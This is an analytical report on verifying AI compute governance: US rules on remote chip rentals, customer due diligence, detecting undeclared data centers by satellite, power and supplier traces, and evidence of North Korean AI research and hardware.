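Customer due diligence means a seller or data center checking who its customers are, who owns them and what they will do. The rule requires a chip supplier to ask the data center, before shipping, how it checks its customers and whether any restricted company directly or indirectly owns or controls them. The supplier must keep the answers, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

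If the data center refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The supplier can rebut this by resolving the concern before it ships. Even without the presumption, a supplier cannot protect itself by avoiding the question, because "knowledge" in the export rules includes being aware of a high probability of prohibited use (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026).

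An investigator can learn more from a refusal in Malaysia or Singapore than from a blocked inspection in China, because the data center usually decides for itself whether to answer. But the presumption also applies to a data center that can't answer. Local privacy law may forbid it to share customer files, or the customer may be a reseller that won't name its own customers. The presumption is a sensible reason to hold a shipment, since the supplier can still ship once it has the information, but it would be poor evidence that the data center serves a Chinese company.

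A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) includes a related requirement among its conditions for licensing chip exports to China: the recipient must screen its customers to prevent unauthorized remote access.

### Which records would show the user

No single record identifies the company behind a rental, so an investigator would want several kinds:

| Record | What it can show | Who holds it | How it can mislead |
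|---|---|---|---|
| Rental contract | The named customer, the number of chips and the dates | Data center or reseller | The customer may be a shell company |
| Ownership records | Who controls the customer and where the ultimate parent is | Company registers, the customer, its bank | A nominee may hold the shares for someone else |
| Payments | Who is paying | Banks, the data center | An affiliate or a broker may pay |
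| Allocation logs | Which account used which chips, and when | Data center | They identify an account and not a person, and the operator can edit them |

Allocation logs, which come from the software that assigns servers to customers, are the best evidence of how much computing power a customer used, since a contract shows only what it was entitled to use. Suppose a contract gives a Singapore startup 500 H100s, but the logs show its account running on 2,000 for three months. If ownership records show that the startup has a Chinese parent company, it has exceeded the threshold. If the parent is in Singapore but a company in Shenzhen pays the bills, an investigator should ask who the startup is working for.

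These records still don't show what the customer built. An investigator would need access to the customer's files, staff or finished model to find that out, though a long run on thousands of chips suggests that the customer was training something.

### Who can be made to produce them

BIS cannot order a Malaysian company to hand over its records in Johor, but it can require suppliers to ask for them and block shipments to a data center that refuses. This works as long as the data center wants more American chips, and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement depends on the same incentive. An operator that has all the chips it needs, or can buy from Huawei, has less reason to comply.

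When a US company operates the data center, American authorities can go directly to the operator, because they can order a US company to hand over many records that it keeps abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), by Richardson, Yi and colleagues, examines public information on 775 data-center projects outside the United States. US companies operated 48% of the projects, weighted by investment value, which the study uses as a rough measure of computing capacity.

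So Washington may have legal power over the operators of nearly half of this capacity, in addition to its power over chip sales. The figure is based on company announcements, and Richardson and colleagues call it an initial estimate. It covers data centers of all kinds, so the share for AI chips could be quite different. A building's operator also may not know who uses the servers in it. In many data centers, tenants install their own servers and rent them out, so the customer list belongs to the tenant, which may not be American.

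For the other half, the host state is still the best source. Malaysia and Singapore have working police, courts and company registers, so they can compel a local data center to produce everything in the table. But renting chips to a Chinese company breaks a US rule and not necessarily one of their own. Singapore got around the same problem for hardware in 2025, when its prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about who would receive servers. Lying to a supplier is a crime in Singapore, so the charge did not depend on US export rules. A customer that hides its Chinese parent company from a data center might face a similar charge if the data center had asked who owned it.

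### Malaysia's disclosure requirement

Malaysia has begun to collect some evidence itself. In July 2025 its trade ministry began requiring a permit to export or transship high-performance AI chips of American origin. The Vanguard USA reported that in November 2026, around the time of the US rule, the trade minister said data centers in Malaysia would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use.

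The two figures are more useful together. At the 1.3 kilowatts per chip used in the Thai calculation, a data center that imported 10,000 chips should draw about 13 megawatts when they are all busy. If it draws only 4 megawatts, most of the chips are idle, still in boxes or somewhere else. If it imported 1,000 chips and draws 13 megawatts, it may have undeclared chips or be running thousands of ordinary servers. Malaysian officials could visit the data center to investigate either mismatch.

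The government can also compare a data center operator's declared imports with customs records, and its declared power use with the electricity supplier's meter readings. The operator would have to falsify records held by others to hide a large discrepancy.

As reported, though, the requirement does not cover customers. It would help show whether the chips are in Malaysia and in use, but a data center that rents every chip to a Chinese developer would still comply. Malaysia could also require reporting of large customers and their parent companies. Its government may not want to, since Chinese companies also invest there and the rentals bring in money. The US threat to consider penalties for countries that tolerate evasion is presumably meant to make it more willing.

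### Doubts about BIS's authority

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS power over exports of goods, software and technology, but a data center in Johor that rents out chips it already owns doesn't obviously export anything. BIS had advised that such services fell outside its rules. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over them, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale therefore finds it unclear whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule.

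Export controls ordinarily let BIS require a license before a seller ships a chip, depending on how the buyer will use it, and BIS can fairly ask the seller to find out about that use. BIS has a weaker argument when it tells a foreign company that taking on a new customer counts as a new "transfer" of chips the company has already installed. If a court rejected that argument, suppliers would probably still have to check data centers before shipping, but BIS could lose control over a data center that changes its customers afterward.

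The rule's unusual origin may add to these doubts. BIS (2026) announced it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the agencies were divided. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Authorship by other departments does not make the rule unlawful, but the agency responsible for enforcing it may not have wanted it.

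### Shell customers and small rentals

The Chinese company in the hard-drive case shows how little a contract may reveal about a customer. It had first rented through a subsidiary in Singapore. When checks there became stricter, the Malaysian data center asked it to set up a Malaysian company, which had three local directors and an offshore holding company as its parent, the Wall Street Journal reported. A supplier who asked only for the customer's name and address would have found a Malaysian business.

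The new rule is harder to evade because it applies according to a company's ultimate owner and covers work done for someone else. But it works only if someone identifies the real owner. Offshore registers may not publish shareholders, and a nominee can hold shares under a private agreement. A founder can also genuinely move a company's headquarters from Beijing to Singapore. If no restricted company owns the relocated company or receives its models, its rental of computing power appears to fall outside the license requirement, even if the same engineers do the same work.

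Small rentals are another gap. A developer could rent 700 H100s from each of 15 unrelated data centers, 10,500 in all, with every operator below the threshold. Training one model across all the sites would be difficult because the chips have to exchange data constantly, and the sites might then count as linked. Running a finished model is much easier because each site can run its own copy. Each operator would see one medium-sized customer, perhaps under a different company name, and could truthfully report that it had broken no rule.

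To find such a pattern, someone would have to collect customer records from many data centers, including those below the threshold, and look for shared owners, directors or payers. Banks routinely look for split payments in this way, using records of their own accounts. A data center can't see its competitors' customers, so a government would have to do the search.

### Staff and costs

BIS would struggle to do that job, since it already has trouble following up on failed end-use checks. Under the new rule, it must also process license applications for five more countries, monthly reports from suppliers, requests from existing data centers and voluntary disclosures. The rule relies on suppliers and operators to do most of the checking, which saves staff time but leaves BIS dependent on companies that earn money from the customers they investigate.

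Lawful companies bear much of the burden. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that operators may need information about their customers' customers and that existing contracts may not entitle them to it. An operator may have to renegotiate with every reseller, and small cloud companies have fewer lawyers to do this than large ones. Katten recommends contracts that ban resale to restricted companies and let the operator audit customers or cut them off.

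Some of this burden is hard to avoid because only the operator sees both the customer's account and the chips it uses. The cost is easiest to justify for large rentals, where the customer already negotiates a contract and pays millions of dollars. An operator with 20 customers of that size can reasonably find out who owns each one. Checking thousands of customers who rent a few chips for a weekend would cost far more and reveal little, unless several of them shared an owner.

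## Finding an undeclared data center from outside the country

Customer records help only if investigators know which data center to request them from. An undeclared data center is a facility with significant AI compute that its operator has not reported to those entitled to know. If the host state won't help find one, investigators have to look for the physical and commercial traces that a large computing site leaves.

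The servers at a hypothetical site with 100,000 H100-class chips would draw 130 megawatts, at the 1.3 kilowatts per chip used in the Thai calculation. Cooling and electrical losses add to that. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group sizes data centers, assumes that a building's peak demand is 1.2 to 1.4 times its computing load, or 156 to 182 megawatts here. At Epoch's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt of computing load, the site would cost about $4.9 billion. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists a real site in Nebraska with the equivalent of 199,000 H100s and 237 megawatts of computing load.

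### What a 130-megawatt site gives away

| Sign | What produces it | Who can observe it | Innocent facility that looks the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | Cleared land, large halls, new roads | Anyone with satellite images | Warehouse or factory |
| Cooling equipment | The need to remove the chips' heat | Anyone with sharp satellite images | Ordinary data center or cryptocurrency mine |
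| Heat in infrared images | Warm air or water leaving the site | Operators of thermal satellites, or of drones that can fly over | Steelworks, power station or cryptocurrency mine |
| Grid or generator supply | A large load that barely changes from day to night | Satellites see the equipment, but only the electricity company sees the load | Cryptocurrency mine, cold store or chemical plant |
| Specialized suppliers | Orders for chillers, transformers and generators | The suppliers and their governments | Ordinary data center or hospital |
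| Staff | Builders, technicians and engineers | Intelligence agencies, journalists, whistleblowers | Ordinary data center |

The hall is easy to see but not very distinctive. Koopmanschap and Barten cite about 2,000 square meters for a 10-megawatt facility. At the same density, a 130-megawatt facility would need 26,000 square meters, or three to four soccer fields. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives a simple way to rule out a warehouse, which typically has only trucks and loading areas around its edges. A series of images also shows when the builders cleared the land and put on the roof. But a developer who installs the chips in an existing factory avoids leaving most of this evidence.

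Cooling equipment is more revealing. Epoch looks for rectangular units with fans on the roof or beside the building, along with rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. It can also estimate a site's size from the fans. At one Google building in Omaha, it counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, 5.5 meters across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. Calculating from the water flow in a permit document gave almost exactly the same capacity. At 30 megawatts per tower, the hypothetical site would need at least five towers.

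The method can fail badly when the analyst misidentifies the cooling equipment or can't easily see it. Epoch once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. It also found that Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Even so, Epoch expects 80% of its estimates of computing load to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

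Infrared images can show whether a site is running, which an ordinary photograph often can't. Epoch sometimes uses thermal images from drones, but a drone has to fly over or near the site, and the host state can refuse to allow that. Satellites don't need permission, but their resolution varies widely. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) gives a resolution of 100 meters for thermal images from Landsat-8, a US government satellite, and 3.5 meters for those from HotSat-2, a commercial one. The hypothetical hall would fill fewer than three of Landsat's pixels.

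A data center's power supply is hard to hide, but it can be mistaken for that of another kind of facility. A data center drawing 130 megawatts uses about as much power as 119,000 American homes, and its load stays nearly flat day and night. Most commercial buildings don't have such a flat load, but cold stores, telephone exchanges, some factories and cryptocurrency mines do. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with some sites as large as 500 megawatts.

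Only the electricity company can see a site's load curve, and a company in an uncooperative state won't share it. An analyst can see the substation and power lines from above, but the federation warns that substations may be indoors, especially in hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates. A site that generates its own power needs fuel and turbines, which have visible exhaust stacks. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart note that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. They think a state could secretly arrange hundreds of megawatts, though not easily.

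Supplier evidence is useful because much of it is outside the host state. A data center needs many specialized parts besides chips, and the company that sold the cooling towers has a delivery address and probably a maintenance contract. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) suggests using both suppliers' public statements and documents they disclose privately. An order for chillers alone is weak evidence, since hospitals buy them too, while orders for chillers, transformers and dozens of large generators from a company with no known data center are much more suspicious. But a buyer can use intermediaries, as Company-1's customers allegedly did in the Thai case, and a Chinese manufacturer has little reason to disclose its records to the US government.

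People who work on an undeclared data center may know what the equipment is for. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in papers on three AI models and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out the workers who build and maintain the data centers. Those running a secret project would try to involve fewer people, and an electrician at the site may know only that the building uses a great deal of power. Still, foreign engineers eventually go home, where the host state has less control over what they say.

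A post on the forum LessWrong, *aml for ai as a verification mechanism*, proposes combining traces like these with job advertisements, building permits and water use. The idea is sound, but the post relies on US government databases for electricity, permits and water. In a country that publishes no such data, only satellite images, maps and any job advertisements the operator posts would remain of its sources.

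### Searching without a tip

Epoch estimated in December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30% to 79%. That is well above the 15% of chips that Koopmanschap and Barten reported, but the two figures are from different dates and measure different things. Neither shows what share of secret sites would be found, because Epoch mostly studies data centers whose owners announced them, applied for permits or attracted news coverage.

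Epoch's search in Mississippi shows how much a tip matters. The New York Times had reported new Amazon data centers in the state, and Epoch learned that some were in Madison County. Its researchers searched images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land and compared the buildings with an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. Without the newspaper's report, they would have had to search the whole state, or would not have known to search at all.

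Searching a whole country is expensive. The federation puts commercial images at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, depending on their sharpness and the area. Libya covers about 1.76 million square kilometers, so one complete set at the lowest price would cost

1.76 million × $15 ≈ $26 million

The cheapest images may not be sharp enough. The federation says an analyst needs a resolution of 50 centimeters or better to identify most of the features, and 30 centimeters or better for the small fans on some chillers. It would cost less to look for newly cleared land near power lines or gas pipelines in free, blurrier images from the European satellite Sentinel-2, then buy sharp images of those places. This would find a new site in the open but miss a data center inside an old factory.

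Koopmanschap and Barten think a site of 100,000 chips would be difficult to conceal, but they don't think anyone can rule one out. They use chip sales to set a rough upper bound of ten such sites. Epoch could not trace 4.5 million chips to a named company, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million to remain unexplained after further work. This doesn't show that any hidden site exists, since those chips could belong to thousands of small owners.

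### Why small sites favor other evidence

Satellite images become much less useful for finding data centers below about 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten take this figure from researcher Joshua Clymer's test of software that judges whether an image shows a data center. The software recognized every site in his sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four sites is a tiny sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a better effort, or an intelligence agency, might find smaller data centers.

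Cooling equipment makes large data centers easier to spot than small ones. Large cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so several towers beside a 2,000-square-meter hall would be unusual. A 1-megawatt site can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hotel or supermarket, and a site with 100 chips fits in a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

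A developer may be able to exploit this by splitting one large site into many small ones. In distributed training, several data centers train the same model and exchange updates over a network. Scher and Thiergart describe 20 sites with 5,000 chips each, which together match the hypothetical site. Each would need about 6 megawatts, roughly what 5,500 American homes use. They suggest that a government determined to break an agreement would accept a 30% higher cost to split the work.

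For this reason they would rather track chips than search for data centers. Monitors can start at the few factories that make advanced chips, and splitting a cluster into 20 parts doesn't reduce the number of chips to account for. They also recommend monitoring data center construction, but expect it to be less reliable on its own.

Baker and colleagues reach a similar ranking. They describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle detect violations on its own. Three rely on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues list satellite images, news reports, supplier information and inspections of suspicious sites among 15 supplementary methods, in most cases because a violator could evade them even if monitors used them well. They argue that whistleblowers and checks on a random sample of chips, from manufacture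 to destruction, could still work when a developer uses many small clusters. Spreading training very widely would probably also involve more accomplices, any of whom might talk.

They are less sure how well the personnel methods would work, because a state can restrict the secret to a few people it vets and watches, and AI systems may reduce the number of engineers a project needs.

In *Verification for International AI Governance* (University of Oxford, 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that distributed training will lose little efficiency, and conclude that any rules must cover small data centers as well as large ones. They think satellites and intelligence can reveal the "broad shape" of a state's investment in computing and power, but not what its computers are calculating. To check the calculations, they favor verification hardware in the data centers, which they think governments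 could have working within a few years if they invested seriously.

These rankings suit a weak-oversight jurisdiction less well than an agreement between governments that accept monitoring, which is the main focus of all three reports. The chips in a secret site there were probably smuggled in, so chip tracking has already failed or never covered them. Interviews and whistleblower protection need the host state's cooperation, which an unwilling state won't give. The remaining sources are images, suppliers, and people who talk after they leave. Images are useful even when they find only large sites, because they push a violator toward small ones, which cost more and are harder to run.

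### Could someone hide a data center underwater?

Teague and colleagues examined a more unusual option, hiding a data center on the seabed. Companies have put data centers there for commercial reasons, since cold seawater replaces chillers and cooling towers. Microsoft kept a steel cylinder with 864 servers on the seabed off Scotland's Orkney Islands from 2018 to 2020. Fewer than 1% of the servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land, but Microsoft later ended the project. The Chinese company Highlander runs pods of about 400 servers at a depth of about 35 meters off the island of Hainan.

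A site with 100,000 H100-equivalent chips would be much larger. Teague and colleagues estimate that it would need 150 to 200 megawatts, a figure that includes network switches and allows for denser chips. That means 75 to 100 pods at 2 megawatts each, and nobody has independently verified an underwater pod of that size. They still consider the power supply feasible, since undersea cables routinely carry much more. Cooling would be easier than on land.

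The greatest difficulty with an underwater data center is maintenance. Technicians often repair large training clusters by unplugging a network connector and plugging it back in. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, about one every three hours. If interruptions grew in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. An operator could install spare chips and connections instead of sending divers, but Teague and colleagues expect this to take a great deal of money and time. They conclude that only a well-resourced state would attempt it, and only to hide the site.

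Whether a satellite could detect the heat depends mostly on how fast the water moves. The increase in water temperature is roughly

temperature rise = heat released ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of site × depth of mixing)

In open coastal water, the temperature naturally varies by 0.3 to 0.5°C, so a smaller rise goes unnoticed. With 200 megawatts of heat, a site 100 meters wide and water that mixes to 10 meters, the rise stays below 0.3°C if the current is faster than

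200 million ÷ (4 million × 0.3 × 100 × 10) ≈ 0.17 meters per second

Most coastal currents are well above that. In a calm lake, 150 megawatts could warm the surface by 0.7°C, or by 2.4°C in summer, when only the top layer mixes. An operator would therefore avoid lakes and sheltered inlets, even though construction there would be easier to hide.

Sound carries farther but is hard to attribute. The site's transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, twice the frequency of the electricity supply. Teague and colleagues estimate that a floating microphone could pick up the hum from 5 to 20 kilometers away. A host state's territorial sea extends 22 kilometers from its coast, so the microphone would probably have to be inside it. Ships, pumping stations and wind farms make similar sounds, and a single offshore turbine may well be louder than the whole site. To confirm a suspicion, someone would probably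 have to send an underwater drone with sonar, which the host state could detect.

Ordinary and radar satellites can't detect a data center pod 35 meters underwater, but they can detect its construction, which is the most promising evidence in the study. Only about 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables that such a site needs. These ships carry transponders that broadcast their position, and radar satellites can spot a ship that has turned its transponder off. Few factories can build the pressure-resistant hulls, and repair ships would have to keep returning to the site. The best opportunity to find the site is before the cable is in place.

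Teague and colleagues judge a mine or an ordinary industrial building a much more likely hiding place than an underwater site. Trucks can deliver the equipment among normal shipments, and technicians can walk in every day. A running site may be easier to detect on land, where its heat has to be released, but its construction attracts far less attention. A weak-oversight jurisdiction without its own shipyards has even more reason to avoid building underwater, because it would have to hire foreign ships whose owners might notice what they were installing.

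### Illegal cryptocurrency mining in Libya

Libya has already had a version of this problem. Cryptocurrency mines earn digital coins by running specialized computers around the clock, so from outside they look much like AI data centers. Libya's electricity is heavily subsidized, and its rival governments have struggled to enforce national rules. The central bank declared virtual currencies illegal in 2018. Even so, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research center that maps Bitcoin mining, put Libya's share of the world total at about 0.6% in 2021. Bitcoin mining worldwide used roughly 100 terawatt-hours that year, so Libya's miners drew on average about

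0.006 × 100 terawatt-hours ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 70 megawatts

That is about half the load of the hypothetical site, though spread over an unknown number of buildings.

The Cambridge researchers made their 0.6% estimate for Libya without the country's help. Miners usually join pools, which combine many miners' computers and share the earnings, and some pools gave the researchers the approximate locations of their members' internet addresses. Miners can disguise those addresses, so the estimate is uncertain, and it doesn't show where individual mines are. AI training has no equivalent of these pools, so even a national total is harder to estimate.

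Finding individual cryptocurrency mines required local authorities. In June 2023, Libya's public prosecutor announced the arrest of 50 Chinese nationals at a mining operation in Zliten, on the coast east of Tripoli. The central bank's ban, issued five years earlier, had not stopped foreigners from bringing in machines and dozens of workers. Public accounts don't establish how investigators found the site, how much power it drew or how long it had run, so we can't infer from this case how long a 130-megawatt site would have gone unnoticed.

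An AI site would also be harder to run there than a mining site. Each mining computer works almost independently, so a miner can restart after a power cut and lose little. A large training run stops when part of the cluster fails, as Meta's interruptions show. A developer in a country with an unreliable grid would probably need its own power plant, which would also be visible from above.

### How much a sighting proves

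An investigator who finds a suspicious building still has to decide how likely it is to be the site. Suppose that, before anyone looks, there is a 5% chance that a particular region has an undeclared 130-megawatt AI data center. Suppose too that a satellite search has a detection probability of 80%, meaning it flags a region that has such a site 80% of the time. Its false-alarm rate, the chance that it flags a region without one, is 2%. These numbers are only illustrative. If the search flags the region, the probability of a site becomes

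(0.05 × 0.80) ÷ (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 0.040 ÷ 0.059 ≈ 68%

If the search finds nothing, it becomes

(0.05 × 0.20) ÷ (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.98) = 0.010 ÷ 0.941 ≈ 1%

A 10% detection probability seems generous for a 5-megawatt site, since Clymer's software missed every site that small. The false-alarm rate should be higher, perhaps 5%, because many more ordinary buildings look like a data center of that size.

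| | 130-megawatt site | 5-megawatt site |
|---|---|---|
| Detection probability | 80% | 10% |
| False-alarm rate | 2% | 5% |
| Probability before the search | 5% | 5% |
| Probability after a sighting | 68% | 10% |
| Probability after a clean search | 1% | 5% |

A search that finds no small site barely changes what the investigator knows. This result is easy to misread, because "we looked and found nothing" sounds just as reassuring as it would after a search for a large site.

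Even for the large site, if the host state hides the cooling equipment well enough to cut the detection probability to 30%, a search that finds nothing leaves a nearly 4% chance that the site exists, instead of 1%. The false-alarm rate would be far above 2% in a region with several cryptocurrency mines and might be below 2% in one with no industry.

A second kind of evidence helps only if its errors differ from those of the first. Suppose infrared images flag 60% of real sites and 10% of other places. If these errors were independent of the first search's errors, a second flag would raise the probability that a site is real from 68% to about 93%. But both searches would flag a cryptocurrency mine, which has the same cooling equipment and gives off the same heat. An invoice for AI chips or a former technician's account is stronger evidence, because a mine is unlikely to produce either.

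The same calculation also shows what a developer gains by splitting up a large site. Suppose someone spreads 100,000 chips over 20 regions out of 1,000, and monitors search them all at the rates for small sites. The chance that they flag at least one of the 20 is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

On average, investigators would flag two real data centers and 49 places without one. If inspectors could visit all 51, they would have a good chance of uncovering the whole scheme. If the host state refuses, investigators need records or witnesses to tell which sites are real.

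## North Korea: what research papers and company records reveal about AI work

North Korea expelled the last UN nuclear inspectors in 2009 and is unlikely to admit a team looking for AI chips. Satellite images might reveal a very large data center, but they could easily miss a building with a few hundred chips. Outsiders therefore rely on what North Korean scientists and companies publish, and on traces that North Koreans leave abroad, such as a co-author's files, an intercepted shipment or an account with an American AI company.

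### Counting research papers

38 North, a research project linked to the Stimson Center in Washington, published two studies of North Korean AI research in 2024. One of them, *North Korea's International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research*, searched Scopus, a database of peer-reviewed literature, for North Korean AI papers from 2017 to 2023, using about 800 terms from North Korea's legal standards for AI vocabulary and the index of an AI textbook. The search found 161 papers, about 23 a year, which put North Korea 145th among 160 countries. China, in first place, had about 860,000.

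The count of 161 may include papers that have little to do with AI, because some of the search terms, such as principal component analysis, are ordinary statistics. It probably also misses some AI papers, because the database leaves out North Korean journals that often carry them, such as *Information Science* and the *Journal of Kim Il Sung University*.

The clearest example of military interest in 38 North's *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) is a 2022 paper in *Information Science*. The paper used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to raise a score. The score depended on whether the program won the battle, what share of its shells hit the enemy, and how long it survived. The paper also cited a Chinese study of air combat whose lead author works for a military institution. 38 North infers that the researchers had artillery battles in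 mind. This is plausible, but the paper's Korean title refers to a "battle game", which could also mean an ordinary computer game, and the paper does not explain what the program was simulating.

Most of the other examples are civilian, such as arranging fuel in a power reactor, controlling the motors of industrial robots and recognizing printed Chinese characters. Such a paper is good evidence that someone at a named institution understood a method and applied it to a problem. But a lack of papers on a subject is poor evidence that the country isn't working on it, because the state controls what its scientists may publish and weapons laboratories have strong reasons not to publish.

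A larger sample helps, because a single unpublished project could change the conclusions drawn from 161 papers. A study of North Korea's chemical weapons potential, led by the Royal United Services Institute in London, combined more than 30,000 patents and journal articles, according to DW's *North Korea* (2026).

### Foreign co-authors

North Korean authors wrote with colleagues at 45 universities and institutes in at least 12 countries. Chinese institutions took part in roughly 70 publications. Investigators can question these colleagues because they live outside North Korea. They know who did which part of the work and may have drafts, emails and data.

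A joint paper published after a ban does not by itself show a breach of sanctions. The UN Security Council banned scientific and technical cooperation with North Korea in November 2016, and a paper on robot motors by North Korean, Chinese and US-based researchers appeared in 2017. The same four people had published a similar paper in 2016 that listed some of the same Chinese grants. 38 North concludes that the work may have ended before the ban.

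Matching names is another source of error. The battle paper lists Ri Jong Hyok as lead author. 38 North found a Ri Jonghyok at Kim Il Sung University who had written with Chinese scientists, including one at the telecommunications company China Unicom, which is under US financial restrictions. They may be the same person, but a shared name is weak evidence. 38 North also had to correct the database, which had listed some South Korean institutions as North Korean.

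### What the papers reveal about hardware

38 North's studies give no list of the chips that the authors used. The better source is the Institute for National Security Strategy (INSS), a research institute funded by the South Korean government. It examined AI papers that North Koreans published in international journals between 2023 and 2026. According to 羅 (2026), in *語音合成至人臉辨識！北韓瘋「發展AI」 避制裁使用輝達骨灰級顯卡*, it found three processors:

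- Nvidia's Tesla P100, a server chip
- Nvidia's GeForce RTX 2070, a graphics card for gaming computers
- Qualcomm's Snapdragon 820, a smartphone chip

All three date from 2016 to 2018, and US export controls bar their sale to North Korea. The INSS concludes that North Korean institutes have at least small research servers and consumer graphics cards, but may not have any large AI infrastructure.

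Those chips are far too slow to train anything like the strongest models of 2024, which took about 10^25 operations. A P100 performs roughly 2 × 10^13 operations a second, about a fiftieth of what an H100 does. Even if a laboratory had 100 of them, a number chosen only for illustration, training such a model at a third of full speed would take

10^25 ÷ (100 × 2 × 10^13 × ⅓) ≈ 1.5 × 10^10 seconds

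or about 475 years. The chips are adequate for the work in the papers, which includes face recognition, speech synthesis and tracking objects in video.

The papers are fairly good evidence that the researchers had access to these three chips, because an author has little reason to lie about using a banned chip. They are much weaker evidence that nobody in North Korea has an H100, because authors can leave out a chip that would embarrass a supplier, and papers appear months or years after the experiments. The papers also don't show where a chip is. If a paper has a Chinese co-author, the computer may be in a Chinese city such as Harbin.

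Secondhand accounts can add errors. U.Today's *Banned GPUs Help North Korea Expand Crypto Heists* (2025), relaying a South Korean newspaper's account of an earlier report, called the graphics card an "RTX 2700", which Nvidia has never made. Its headline also linked the cards to cryptocurrency theft. According to MLex's *North Korea's AI research heightens cyber risks, South Korean institute warns* (2025), the INSS wrote only that the algorithms in North Korean research could support surveillance, hidden identities and more convincing deception.

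### A chatbot on state television

In October 2026, Kim Il Sung University and a Pyongyang software company, Phurunhanul Trading, showed a chatbot called Fountain of Wisdom at a technology fair. A banner advertised a generative AI model in "our style", which usually means made in North Korea. State television later broadcast a demonstration of the chatbot answering questions in Korean and English.

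The broadcast did not show which model produced the answers or what hardware it ran on. Martyn Williams of 38 North thinks the developers probably used a foreign open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), such as Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen. Exame's *Coreia do Norte apresenta chatbot que proíbe perguntas sobre política* (2026) stresses that this is a hypothesis. Tom's Hardware's *North Korea shows off new 'Fountain of Wisdom' AI chatbot* lists other possibilities, including a model the university trained itself.

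The possibilities imply very different amounts of compute. Training a capable model from scratch could take thousands of modern chips. A finished model with 8 billion weights, compressed to half a byte each, takes up only 4 gigabytes and fits on a single RTX 2070, which has 8 gigabytes of memory, although serving many users at once would take more cards. The demonstration is therefore consistent with the old hardware described in the research papers.

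Other evidence supports Williams's guess. Choi Hyun-kyu, who studies North Korean science at a South Korean state institute, told a forum in May 2026 that the country imports foreign open-source models and adapts them heavily. According to 머니투데이's *정신 노동까지 대신한다"…북한 최고 엘리트가 개발한 AI 봤더니* (2026), he also described a Kim Il Sung University paper on the structure of ChatGPT and LLaMA, Meta's open-weight model, and a planned North Korean system called Ryongma 1.0. He warned that North Korea's performance claims still need checking. Someone with Fountain of Wisdom's weights could compare them directly with Gemma's and Qwen's, but a television clip does not allow that.

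Company advertising needs similar caution. The Yalu River Technology Development Company claims in a flyer that its security cameras use neural networks and that it works with technology companies from more than 20 countries. The second claim would be easier to check, because investigators could question any foreign partners they identified.

### What sanctions investigators have reported

A UN Panel of Experts used to monitor the sanctions on North Korea for the Security Council. Governments sent it information, including reports of cargo they had intercepted. Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate in March 2024, and the panel closed the next month, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT)*. The United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other governments set up the MSMT that October to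 replace it.

An intercepted shipment can be excellent evidence of what someone tried to send, by what route and from which seller. But seizure totals leave out the shipments that got through, so they give only a minimum for the number attempted. The total of known schemes for smuggling chips to China is a minimum for the same reason.

The MSMT's reports have concentrated on subjects other than AI. The first, in May 2025, covered military cooperation with Russia, and the second, in October 2025, covered hacking and North Koreans who do computer work for foreign companies. The MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) covers workers abroad and has no chapter on AI or chips.

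The public account of how AI chips reach North Korea is mostly inference. The INSS thinks they may come through secondhand markets or third countries, and in November 2025 it suggested a roundabout network centered on China that used shippers and financial channels in Southeast Asia. That fits the smuggling routes in the Thai case, but 羅's article identifies no shipment or seller.

The MSMT's methods would still suit a study of chips. It combines information from member governments with public sources. Before publishing its 2026 report, it notified 35 countries so that they could respond, and the report included replies that gave substantial new information. The main bias comes from who supplies the evidence, since the 11 members are the United States and countries friendly to it, and each decides which intelligence to share. North Korea called the report a fabrication, according to Khaleej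 Times' *North Korea rejects sanctions pressure, vows to defend ties with other countries* (2026).

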